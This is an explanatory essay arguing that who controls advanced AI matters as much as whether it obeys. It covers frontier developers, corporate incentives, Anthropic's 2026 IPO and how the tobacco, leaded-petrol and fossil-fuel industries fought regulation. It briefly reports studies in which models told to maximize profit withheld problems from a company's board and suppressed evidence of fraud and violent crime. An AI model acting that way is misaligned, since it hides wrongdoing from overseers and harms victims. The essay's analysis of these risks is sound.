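# Corporate and state incentives for growth, dominance and regulatory capture, and who should control advanced AI

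## What is the argument, and what does it claim?

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Leading AI companies give it as their main answer to the fear that very capable AI could become dangerous, and researchers disagree about whether it will succeed. Even if it does, and advanced AI systems reliably carry out their instructions, it still matters whose instructions those are. Without any malfunction, a company could use an obedient system to raise its profits at its customers' expense, and a government could use one to watch its citizens.

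The controller of an AI system is the person or body whose instructions the system is designed to follow, and who can change it or stop it. A system is aligned to its controller if it reliably does what the controller intends, whatever that is. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call this direct alignment. They contrast it with social alignment, which takes into account the welfare of everyone the system affects. In one example, Ted builds a tool to screen résumés and removes race from the data because he wants unbiased hiring. The tool infers race from names and addresses anyway, so it doesn't do what Ted intended. In another, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarization, and leaves it running. Better engineering could help Ted, but it wouldn't solve the problem with Mark's system, which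 already does what he wants while harming other people. Economists call such harm an externality.

### The argument in five steps

The argument generalizes from Mark to the companies and states that are building advanced AI:

1. A few companies and states will control advanced AI.
2. AI that is aligned to its controllers advances their aims.
3. Those aims often favour growth or dominance over the public interest, meaning the welfare of everyone a decision affects, including people who have no say in it.
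4. Law, competition and dependence on other people restrain companies and states only in part, and companies and states work to weaken these restraints.
5. So who controls advanced AI matters as much as whether it obeys.

Most parts of the argument already existed when Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) described two races in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. In the corporate race, companies neglect safety as they hurry to be first to market. In the military race, leaders hand decisions to AI because they expect their rivals to do so. In a hypothetical example, a leader who is 99 percent sure of losing a war without a dangerous AI system might think it rational to build it, even at a one-in-ten risk of wiping out humanity. They also wrote that corporations have "long lobbied to weaken laws and policies that restrict their actions", and that AI could entrench the power of those who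 control it. In his 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks turns from safety to ethics by asking how people should direct AI systems once they can make them safe.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that can do virtually any intellectual work. A forum post, *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad*, predicts that most people will fare badly even if AGI does exactly what its creators want, because the likely creators are profit-seeking companies or answer to the Chinese Communist Party. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that an AI system perfectly aligned to an organization can still do harm if the organization's goals conflict with those of other people and institutions.

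### Who controls advanced AI now

Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable AI models of their time, and nearly all of the prominent ones answer to either the United States or China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five American developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The research group estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and SpaceXAI about 0.6 million. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were in front in August 2026, with SpaceX and Meta closing in. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* singles out DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba among Chinese developers. These companies are not entirely free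 to act as they choose. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models faced nearly three weeks of restrictions in June over security concerns, and that OpenAI delayed a model because of government consultations, a delay Axios described as "voluntary", in quotation marks.

But when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model, so the developer no longer controls it alone. Chinese companies have published many of these open-weight models, and the gap with the leading American models can close quickly. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) recounts that in May Anthropic's chief executive put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the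 best American ones on key benchmarks. Still, five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. And in October 2026 the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Open weights therefore spread control of slightly older models more than control of the most advanced ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also voiced concern about AI ending up under a few powerful players, as TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reported in August 2026.

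### Does obedient AI serve only its controller?

An aligned system advances its controller's aims almost by definition. The models companies sell may not be aligned in this sense, since developers train them to refuse some requests. The forum post *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* observes that the major labs tend to call a model "aligned" if it does what users want while also respecting moral norms. But refusals mostly constrain customers, because the developer chooses what the model will refuse and can change this later. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that a small amount of further training can overwrite this kind of behaviour.

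*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports tests in which language models assessed identical scenarios with and without an instruction to maximize profitability, an ordinary company goal. The instruction never told them to ignore safety, but models that received it rated the same dangers as less severe, and their rate of escalating problems to the company's board fell by 13.9 percentage points. An equally forceful instruction to pursue safety produced no comparable shift. These results support the idea that AI will pursue a company's aims beyond what anyone spelled out. They also make it less clear who controls the AI, because the models served profit by keeping information from the board that governs the company, and managers might consider that obedient even though directors probably would not.

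A more basic objection is that people could align AI with everyone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this would defeat the argument as a purely conceptual matter. They call the group whose goals an AI system pursues its alignment target. If the target is a company's leadership, nothing in the system's goals limits how badly it may treat everyone else, whereas a target that includes every being with moral claims leaves nobody out. One commenter on *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad* argues that serving humanity should be no harder technically than serving one person, so which one we get depends on the structures around AI projects.

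That reply barely changes the problem of control. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that human values conflict and change too much to define a single target. Großmann finds it more plausible to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process, as some philosophers propose, but somebody then has to define the fair process. Somebody also has to build the chosen target into the system and keep the power to revise it. At present that would be a frontier developer, or a state with authority over one.

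### Aims and restraints

The argument depends mostly on empirical claims about what companies and states want and what restrains them. The word "often" matters because a company usually earns money by making something people want, and governments do pursue their citizens' safety. Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that competition can produce more useful products. Problems arise when profit or national advantage diverges from the public interest and the restraints are weak. One way restraints weaken is regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence over its own regulation leads to policy that harms the public.

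Dependence on other people is an unusual restraint because AI itself could remove it. Companies need workers, and governments need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, all of whom can make demands in return. *Alignment is not all you need*, another forum post, compares the loss of this restraint to the resource curse, the tendency of countries that live off natural resources to develop poor institutions and high inequality. If AI produced most wealth, rulers everywhere might have as little reason to look after their populations as the rulers of those countries do. Hendrycks and colleagues make a related point that repression has so far required large numbers of willing officials, and AI could remove that need. Both are predictions about AI more capable and more widely used than today's, and neither follows from AI's obedience alone.

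### The weak and strong conclusions

People draw two conclusions from this. The weak one is that someone independent of the companies and states with advanced AI must be able to inspect what they do and stop them. The strong one is that no company or state should have advanced AI at all.

The weak conclusion would hold even if most controllers behaved well most of the time, for the same reason that well-run banks have auditors. The strong conclusion also requires the premises that no check would survive the power such a system confers and that some other arrangement, perhaps including not building the system, would be better. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung come close to the first premise when they write of an AGI able to dominate humanity that "plausibly, no human can be trusted with that amount of power". Hendrycks and colleagues are closer to the weak conclusion. They recommend measures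 such as legal liability for developers, and they warn that keeping AI in the hands of a trusted minority could itself lead to a lasting totalitarian regime.

Some comments on *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad* give reasons to doubt the strong conclusion. One reader notes that certain billionaires seem sincere about using their money to help people. Another thinks that whoever controlled such AI would probably provide for everyone else, because doing so would cost them almost nothing. In that case, most people would live in material comfort but have no control over resources beyond Earth. Whether that is a bad outcome depends partly on values, so better forecasts would not settle the question.

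### How this differs from AI escaping control

The argument about controllers assumes that an AI system does what its controller intends. A more familiar fear is that AI will escape human control altogether. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a misaligned system as one prone to behaviour that conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, and gives resisting shutdown as an example. The term "loss of control" can blur the difference between the two concerns. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), for instance, also uses it for communities that lose influence to AI companies with different goals. Hendrycks and colleagues separate the concerns by treating "rogue AIs" as a distinct category.

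Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that, other things equal, better alignment lowers the risk that AI seizes power but raises the risk that its controllers misuse it. They do not call this an inescapable dilemma, because alignment comes in degrees. However, a partly aligned system might be obedient enough for one catastrophic misuse and still too unreliable to be safe. One can consistently worry about both risks, especially if the same race for advantage that gives controllers bad aims also leads them to deploy systems they do not understand.

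### Are companies like misaligned AI?

Several writers have supported the argument by comparing corporations with misaligned AI. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, the publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) borrows the science fiction writer Charlie Stross's term for corporations, "slow AIs", and says that society has given them one overriding goal, to increase profits and shareholder value. Human executives and directors are nominally in charge, but companies pay them largely in stock options, so the people meant to restrain the company share its goal. *Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI* applies the comparison to AI developers themselves, which seek money and political influence and disclose little about their decisions. Its most striking example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and pressure from employees and investors brought him back.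 The author calls this a failure of corrigibility, the willingness of a system to let its overseers correct it.

The comparison helps because it shows how harm can happen without bad intent. A measure such as quarterly profit stands in for something people value, and the harder an organization pursues the measure, the less it may reflect that value. The comparison also shows why putting a human in charge may change little if that human has the same incentives. A Google DeepMind employee objected in the comments that much of the post would apply equally to individual AI safety researchers. The author answered that individuals lack the labs' money and power, so small flaws in their goals do less damage. This is a reasonable answer, but it means the argument depends mostly on the labs' power and less on their likeness to AI.

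The comparison fails because a company is made up of people, who can refuse an order or resign, and because outsiders can take it to court. Purdue Pharma, one of O'Reilly's examples, marketed the opioid OxyContin as non-addictive and was eventually penalized, though only after much of the damage was done. At OpenAI, staff were able to override the board and rescue the chief executive because the company could not do without them. Staff with that much leverage could, in principle, also stop a chief executive.

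This difference may shrink as AI takes over more of a company's work. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers at McGill University put 16 leading models in a simulated company and told them to maximize its profit. In most instances, the models chose to suppress evidence of fraud and violent crime to protect the company. A human employee who found the same evidence might also have suppressed it, but might instead have gone to the police.

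## Why would a company pursue growth at the public's expense?

A company may keep growing even when its growth harms people, because the company doesn't pay for all the damage, its managers gain from its size, or investors prefer companies that put returns first.

### Harm the company doesn't pay for

Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to release a model. The release would earn it $100 million but do $300 million of expected harm to people who are neither customers nor shareholders, perhaps because fraudsters will use the model against them. (Expected harm is the sum of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability.) A few victims will sue and win, which the company expects to cost it $20 million.

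The company stands to earn 100 and lose 20, so it releases the model and gains 80. The victims lose 280 after compensation, which leaves society 200 worse off overall. The company bears 20 of the 300 in harm, or about 7 percent. It would hold the model back only if it had to bear more than a third, because a third of the harm equals the 100 it stands to earn. In general, a company that earns *B* from a release and bears a share *s* of the harm *H* will go ahead unless *s* is greater than *B/H*.

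A rule that made companies pay 40 percent of the harm would therefore stop this release, but not one that earned 150 and did the same damage. Only a company that pays for all the harm has a financial reason to turn down every release that does more damage than it earns. The example also leaves out the benefit to users, who often gain more from a product than they pay for it. If they gained another 250 here, the release would be worth having despite the fraud. Companies also do too little of some good things because the benefits go to others, such as publishing safety research that mostly helps their rivals.

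Lost sales, like lawsuits, can deter a company from doing harm. A model that deletes its users' files or leaks their data will lose sales, and the loss could easily exceed the 80 the company hoped to gain. Much safety work also improves the product, since a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell. But this pressure works only if the injured people, or others who care about them, know whose product was responsible and can take their business elsewhere. The fraud victims in the example could not withdraw their business because they never bought anything.

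The prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026, before first selling shares to the public, shows that a company has to count harms to itself but not harms to the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, observes that about 30 percent of the document concerns risks, but that it treats them as possible costs to Anthropic. It mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the resulting loss of human skills. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, keeps a register of AI harms with the charity Oxfam. Its 103 entries include a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud and a Kenyan worker whose job labelling toxic content was traumatic. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so leaving such people out is no sign of bad faith. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement",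 to cover the harms to everyone else.

### What shareholders want

The economist Milton Friedman famously defended managers who leave such costs to others. In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), he argued that an executive is an employee of the company's owners and should run it as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible while obeying the law and ethical custom. People now call this view shareholder primacy. He argued that an executive who cuts pollution further than the law or the company's interest requires is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or workers and deciding alone how to spend the money. Friedman thought taxing and spending were jobs for government. He also doubted that executives would know how to do them well, and expected shareholders to fire any who tried.

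Friedman thought companies should seek profit "within the rules of the game", which excluded fraud. In the example above, government would have to change the rules to make the release unprofitable. The doctrine therefore relies on governments to write adequate rules in time, and on companies not to write the rules themselves. Friedman rejected on principle the argument that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics. He wrote that people who make it have failed to persuade a majority and want to get their way undemocratically.

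Friedman also allowed that owners might want something other than money, as the founders of a hospital do. The economists Hart and Zingales (2017) give this possibility much more weight in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. They point out that shareholders are ordinary people, some of whom already pay extra for electric cars or free-range chicken. Friedman's view was that such people could give their profits to charity. Hart and Zingales reply that this works only when someone can undo the harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it, which is often impossible.

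They illustrate the point with a company that can make $100 cleanly, or $150 while doing $60 of damage to other people. The clean option is better overall, because the dirty one is worth only $90 after subtracting the damage. A shareholder with a deciding vote would choose the clean option if they cared about other people's losses at least five-sixths as much as their own, since five-sixths of $60 is the $50 of profit they would give up. The shareholders of the AI company would need much less concern for others, because the harm is larger relative to the profit. The release gains them 80 and leaves its victims 280 worse off, so anyone who gave strangers' losses more than 29 percent of the weight of their own would vote against it.

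In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales describe a dramatic rise in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, sometimes in favour of steps that may lower a company's market value. But shareholders can vote only on proposals that reach the ballot. American rules have long let companies exclude proposals about "ordinary business", which could easily include the release of a product.

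### Size for its own sake

Shareholders want growth only as long as it is profitable, but managers may want more. In *Management entrenchment*, Shleifer and Vishny cite economist William Baumol's 1959 claim that managers pursue sales growth. Robin Marris developed a similar theory in the 1960s based on a company's growth rate. Shleifer and Vishny add that chief executives can make themselves harder to replace by expanding the company in directions that suit their own talents.

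*Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) explains why managers gain from growth. They control more resources, their pay tends to rise with sales, and expansion creates senior posts they can promote people into. The temptation to expand is greatest when a company has free cash flow, the money left after it has funded every worthwhile project. Managers could pay this out to shareholders but often prefer to spend it.

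Jensen's main evidence comes from American oil companies. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, which gave the companies a lot of cash. Falling consumption meant the industry needed to shrink, but they kept exploring for oil. By the estimates Jensen cites, each dollar they spent on finding and developing oil returned from under 60 cents to 90 cents. They also bought businesses they knew little about, such as the retailer Mobil acquired and the office equipment maker Exxon acquired. When an oil company announced more exploration, its share price tended to fall.

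The same research found that other industrial companies' share prices tended to rise when they announced more investment, so investors evidently did not regard expansion as wasteful everywhere. A later review, *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts*, finds that companies at the stage of paying out cash dominate the stock market by value, which would be odd if most managers hoarded money to build empires. Jensen credited takeovers and debt with forcing the oil companies to cut back, but his 1993 paper *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and the Failure of Internal Control Systems* concluded that companies' internal controls had dealt badly with the need to shrink.

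In Jensen's account, empire-building hurts shareholders. An oil company that drills too many wells wastes its owners' money, but its customers may get cheaper petrol. Empire-building hurts the public when a larger company does more uncompensated harm, or when its size gives it power over markets and governments.

Jensen thought the theory mattered less for fast-growing companies with good projects and no spare cash, because they must keep going back to investors, who assess them each time. Most frontier AI developers have fitted that description. It fits Google and Meta less well, since they can also draw on money from their large search and social media businesses.

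### Can only profit-maximizers pay for frontier AI?

Having to keep raising money from investors may protect shareholders from wasteful managers, but some critics of AI companies think it makes things worse for the public. In their view, only companies that maximize profit can stay at the frontier. Training the most capable models takes enormous computing power, which only large technology companies and very large investors can pay for. Those backers have to justify the expense to their own shareholders, so they will hesitate to fund a developer that might shelve a finished model to protect the public more than liability requires when they could fund a less scrupulous rival. A careful developer must then either behave like a profit-maximizer or fall behind, whatever its founders intended.

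The sums involved are enormous. Slashdot's *Anthropic Files to Go Public* (2026) quotes press reports of OpenAI's and Anthropic's spring valuations, and *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives the figures for the two stock market listings that followed.

| Company | Event in 2026 | Valuation | Money raised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Funding round, March | $852 billion | $122 billion |
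| Anthropic | Funding round, May | $965 billion | $65 billion |
| SpaceX, which also makes rockets | Listing, June | $1.77 trillion | $75 billion |
| Anthropic | Listing, November | $1.5 trillion | about $79 billion |

Seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of Anthropic's stock at its listing. OpenAI may also go public, and in June Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said the company would probably have published its prospectus by the time Anthropic set its share price.

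These companies have promised to spend even more. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts them at roughly $800 billion. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases. Anthropic reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than 12 times that of a year earlier. At that rate, $750 billion is about eleven years of revenue, so the company is counting on much more growth.

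Mills reports that some of the agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain obligations could put Anthropic in default on others. Jensen recommended debt because the threat of default keeps managers from wasting money. But the same threat makes it expensive to hold back a model that might be dangerous, since payments are due whether or not the model is on sale. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

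These figures show that a frontier developer needs a lot of revenue, but not that it must earn as much as it possibly can. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand before the listing, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive. A company in that position could give up some profit for a while without running out of money. Backers need to expect a good return, but that still leaves a developer room to decline its most harmful opportunities. It has less room if its rivals accept them.

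Investors don't seem to insist on a pure profit motive either. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which obliges its directors to weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. When the company first filed to go public, *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* suggested that its unusual governance might lower its valuation. Oreskovic reports that Anthropic later sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first suggested. The share price doesn't show whether the buyers were content to earn less for the sake of the mission or expected it never to cost them much.

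Hart and Zingales offer a third possibility, that people who would vote against a harmful policy will still pay full price for shares in a company that has adopted it, because they don't feel responsible for the decision. They use this to explain what they call "amoral drift". Suppose the company in their example is worth $100 if it chooses the clean option and $150 if it chooses the dirty one. A bidder who cares only about money can buy the clean company for $120, switch it to the dirty option and gain $30. Each small shareholder knows that their decision won't settle the outcome, so even the conscientious ones sell. Nobody has a financial reason to do the reverse, because buying the dirty company and cleaning it up loses $50. Hart and Zingales add that takeover defences and court rulings have made such bids much harder in the United States, and that the drift now persists partly because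 directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximize shareholder value.

### Does founder control help?

Founders who keep most of the votes can block a hostile bidder. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company formed by the seven co-founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters. A separate trust elects most of the directors, and the business partners hold mainly non-voting stock. The people who bought shares in November therefore cannot fire a chief executive who puts the public first, as Friedman expected shareholders to do. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares the arrangement with those two founders' similar control of their companies. Fortune (2026) reports that a nonprofit foundation appoints every director at OpenAI.

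Voting control keeps investors from outvoting a founder, who can use that freedom to turn down profit or to build the sort of empire that Jensen hoped takeovers would prevent. It doesn't stop investors and suppliers from withholding money or computing power. Microsoft, for instance, had no seat on OpenAI's board when investors helped bring Sam Altman back. The same company often provides both money and computing power. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an analysis of AI companies' accounts, found that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, which is both an investor in OpenAI and its largest supplier of computing power.

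Competition limits what even a well-meaning founder can achieve. Hart and Zingales note that if one of two rivals chooses a cleaner but more expensive method, it may lose the whole market to the other, which then does even more damage. The first company's shareholders might reasonably decide to do a smaller amount of harm themselves. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do something bad because others would do it anyway. They also show that competition can favour good behaviour when it drives prices so low that the dirty method earns little, because shareholders then give up little by refusing to use it.

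### The harms that slip through

Customers, courts and conscientious shareholders are best at restraining harm that is frequent, quick to appear and easy to trace. A coding assistant that often breaks its users' software will soon lose them. The same forces do much less to restrain slow harms, such as the loss of skills among professionals who rely on AI. By the time anyone can measure the damage, the executives who made the decision may have left and the shareholders who profited may have sold.

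A reckless company can look safe for years if the disasters it risks are rare. If its products have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, it has about a 90 percent chance of getting through a decade without one. Customers and investors will see a good record, and more careful rivals will seem to have wasted money on safety.

Some disasters would also cost more than the company could pay. Suppose that the 300 of expected harm in the first example is a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing 30,000, and that the company has 2,000 in assets. Even if the law made it liable for all the harm, it could lose only its 2,000, so its expected cost would be 20 and it would still release the model. Full liability would deter it only if it had more than 10,000 in assets, or insurance priced to reflect the danger.

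Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A valuation of $1.5 trillion couldn't be relied on to compensate victims either, since the shares would presumably collapse after a catastrophe the company had caused.

Executives and shareholders would also suffer in the worst catastrophes, so they have a personal reason to be careful that the arithmetic leaves out. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. But people who believe a rival would take the same risk anyway may think holding back would do little to make them safer. Stock prices are a poor guide to this kind of danger. Anthropic's shares ended their first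 day of trading 17 percent above the offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). An investor who thought extinction likely had nothing to gain by betting against them, because nobody would be left to pay.

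## How did the tobacco, polluting and hazardous-workplace industries fight protective rules?

Friedman left it to governments to write the rules for business. Several industries fought new rules when scientists found that their products or workplaces were killing people. They disputed evidence that their own staff had often accepted, predicted ruin if a rule passed, and helped to delay rules for years or decades. Lawsuits and leaks have since made many of their internal documents public, so we can compare what these companies knew with what they told the public.

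### Tobacco

In December 1953, as newspapers were reporting studies that linked cigarettes to lung cancer, the presidents of five American cigarette companies met to plan a response. According to the federal appeals court ruling *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (D.C. Circuit, 2009), the companies jointly hired a public relations firm and agreed not to compete by suggesting that their own cigarettes were less risky than others. The agreement removed competition over safety, which is one of the ordinary restraints on a harmful business. Advertising a safer cigarette might have won a company customers, but it would also have reminded every smoker that cigarettes were dangerous.

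According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (2024), John Hill, the head of the public relations firm, also persuaded the executives that funding science would serve them better than shunning it, because research could also sow doubt. On January 4, 1954, the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. They said that nobody had proved that smoking causes lung cancer, that their products did not harm health, and that the question needed more research. They held this position for more than 40 years.

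The claim about proof was not plainly false in 1954. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, the trial ruling that the appeals court was reviewing, Kessler (2006) found that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964 but that scientists did not reach a consensus until the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. But she also found that the companies acknowledged a link between smoking and disease in internal documents while publicly denying it. They continued to deny the link after 1964, when they could no longer point to a real scientific dispute.

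Historians call this tactic manufacturing doubt. In 1969 an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo, "Doubt is our product." The tactic works because regulators and people who sue usually have to show that a product does harm, while the company only has to keep the harm in doubt. Smokers who would rather not quit also have a reason to welcome news that experts disagree.

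To keep the question open, the tobacco companies set up a research council and a trade institute, and staffed the boards with their own executives. According to the D.C. Circuit, these bodies paid for "special projects" intended to produce favourable results and friendly witnesses for lawsuits. When the companies worried that their own studies of secondhand smoke would turn out badly, they created a separate centre to fund the work so that it would look independent. They also sold low-tar brands to worried smokers as less harmful. By the early 1970s the companies knew that people who switched to these brands tended to puff more often and inhale more deeply, and so took in about as much tar as before.

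The US government sued nine manufacturers and two trade bodies in 1999 under a law that Congress had written to fight organized crime. The trial lasted nine months and included almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006 Judge Kessler ruled that the companies had run a racketeering enterprise to defraud smokers, and the appeals court upheld most of that ruling in 2009. The government failed to prove that the companies had deliberately held back designs that could have made cigarettes less hazardous. The court's orders did not apply to one manufacturer, Liggett, because it had already admitted that smoking causes cancer and helped the authorities with their cases against the others.

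Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration broad power over cigarettes only in June 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General's report and 55 years after the Frank Statement. Congress had required warning labels in the 1960s and banned broadcast advertising from 1971, but the 1965 labelling law also stopped states from requiring stronger warnings on packs. The industry wasn't solely to blame for the delay, since tens of millions of voters smoked and tobacco-growing states had influential politicians. The disclosure of internal industry documents did much to end the delay. Smith and McDaniel (2016), in *The Policy Dystopia Model*, recount that someone leaked a few thousand of these documents to a researcher in 1994, and that the industry released millions more under its 1998 settlement with 46 states.

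The delays continued after the tobacco companies lost in court. Kessler ordered them in 2006 to publish corrective statements about smoking. The newspaper and television versions ran in 2017 and 2018, after years of appeals, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

### A catalogue of arguments and tactics

The tobacco archive now holds more than 14 million documents. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore, 2016) used 65 papers, many based on this archive, to classify how the industry fights taxes and marketing rules. It found that the industry prefers to defeat a proposal outright, and otherwise tries to limit the damage to its business.

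| Aim | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Defeat the rule | British American Tobacco got Uzbekistan to replace a planned law with a voluntary advertising code (1994) |
| Delay it | Companies invoked trade agreements and held up large pack warnings in Canada for 11 months (1993) |
| Weaken it | Lobbying watered down Malaysia's first comprehensive tobacco law (1994) |
| Prevent later rules | The industry won US state laws that stopped towns from passing stricter ones (1980s and 1990s) |
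| Overturn it | Lebanon suspended an advertising ban after Philip Morris lobbied ministers (1980) |
| Avoid it | Companies in Malaysia got round an advertising ban by putting cigarette brand colours on fashion and music businesses (1982) |

The "dystopia" in the model's name is the future that the industry predicts if a rule passes. It says that jobs and tax revenue will disappear, smugglers will prosper, courts will strike the rule down, and the poor will pay the most. It also says that the rule won't reduce smoking, and may increase it by giving cigarettes the appeal of something forbidden. The companies rarely dwell on their own lost profits, and present the costs as falling on shopkeepers, farmers and the public. They also prefer other people to make these arguments. In a 1989 document, Philip Morris wrote that it would sometimes need to speak "as independent scientists" and sometimes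 "as the smoker".

Ulucanlar and colleagues counted at least 15 front groups, organizations that looked independent but served the industry. They also found more than 50 alliances with groups that had no obvious stake in tobacco, such as women's organizations whose work on domestic violence the industry supported. In Canada, R.J. Reynolds set up both an anti-smuggling group and a company that kept its own smuggling networks running. The industry then got a tax rise reversed by pointing to the smuggling problem.

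Tobacco companies also used voluntary agreements to keep binding rules away. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) describes a 1989 planning document written for a large British tobacco company. The document shows that companies knew voluntary agreements on labels and marketing did not work, but promoted them for this purpose and to gain access to governments. Experience of this kind is why the international tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry.

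The catalogue is more useful for recognizing a tactic than for measuring its effect, because it records how many papers mention each tactic but doesn't estimate how often the tactic changed a law. Most of the papers on taxes concern rich countries, and some of the events happened decades ago. The model also starts from the assumption that corporate lobbying is not an honest exchange of useful information, so it cannot test whether that is true. A self-serving argument can still be correct. Cigarette taxes, for example, do take a larger share of a poor smoker's income, and a government has to weigh that regardless of who points it out.

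### Leaded petrol

People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1921, engineers at General Motors discovered that a lead compound, tetraethyl lead, stopped car engines from knocking, and in 1924 GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl company to sell it. That October, five workers died after exposure to the compound at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. New York and other places banned the fuel, and Ethyl suspended sales while the Surgeon General appointed a committee to investigate.

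The committee, which had only a few months, reported in 1926 that it had found no good grounds for a ban, but it urged the government to keep studying the effects as more cars used the fuel. For the next four decades the government left most of that research to an industry-funded laboratory run by Ethyl's medical adviser, Robert Kehoe. Kehoe maintained that lead occurs naturally in the body and is harmless below a certain level, and that anyone who disagreed should produce the evidence. The geochemist Clair Patterson did so in 1965. He estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people would naturally, which meant that the levels Kehoe had regarded as normal were the result of pollution.

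The leaded petrol case differs from the tobacco case. The makers knew that the concentrated additive could kill their workers, but they may not have known how much exhaust fumes were harming children. They didn't need to hide evidence of that harm, because hardly anyone outside their control was looking for it.

The delay ended largely because leaded petrol became a problem for a more powerful industry, the carmakers. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required deep cuts in other exhaust pollutants, and carmakers planned to make them with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, began calling for lead-free fuel. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol in 1973, Ethyl and other manufacturers sued, and lost on appeal in 1976 by a single vote. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than a third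 between 1976 and 1980. The final US ban on leaded petrol for cars took effect in 1996, some 70 years after the committee's report. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling it.

### Fossil fuels

The evidence about what fossil fuel companies knew is unusually exact. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared the temperatures later observed with every projection they could find in internal documents and published papers by Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists from 1977 to 2003. They then repeated the comparison, adjusting for differences between the greenhouse gas levels the scientists had assumed and the actual levels, because a model can be right about the climate and wrong about how much coal and oil people will burn.

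Depending on the comparison, 63 to 83 percent of Exxon's projections were accurate. On average, they predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04. The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100 percent means a perfect match with observed warming and zero means no improvement on assuming an unchanged climate. Exxon's projections averaged between 67 and 75 percent, while those NASA's James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent. Exxon's scientists also correctly dismissed the idea of a coming ice age and reasonably estimated how much carbon dioxide the world could emit while keeping warming below 2°C.

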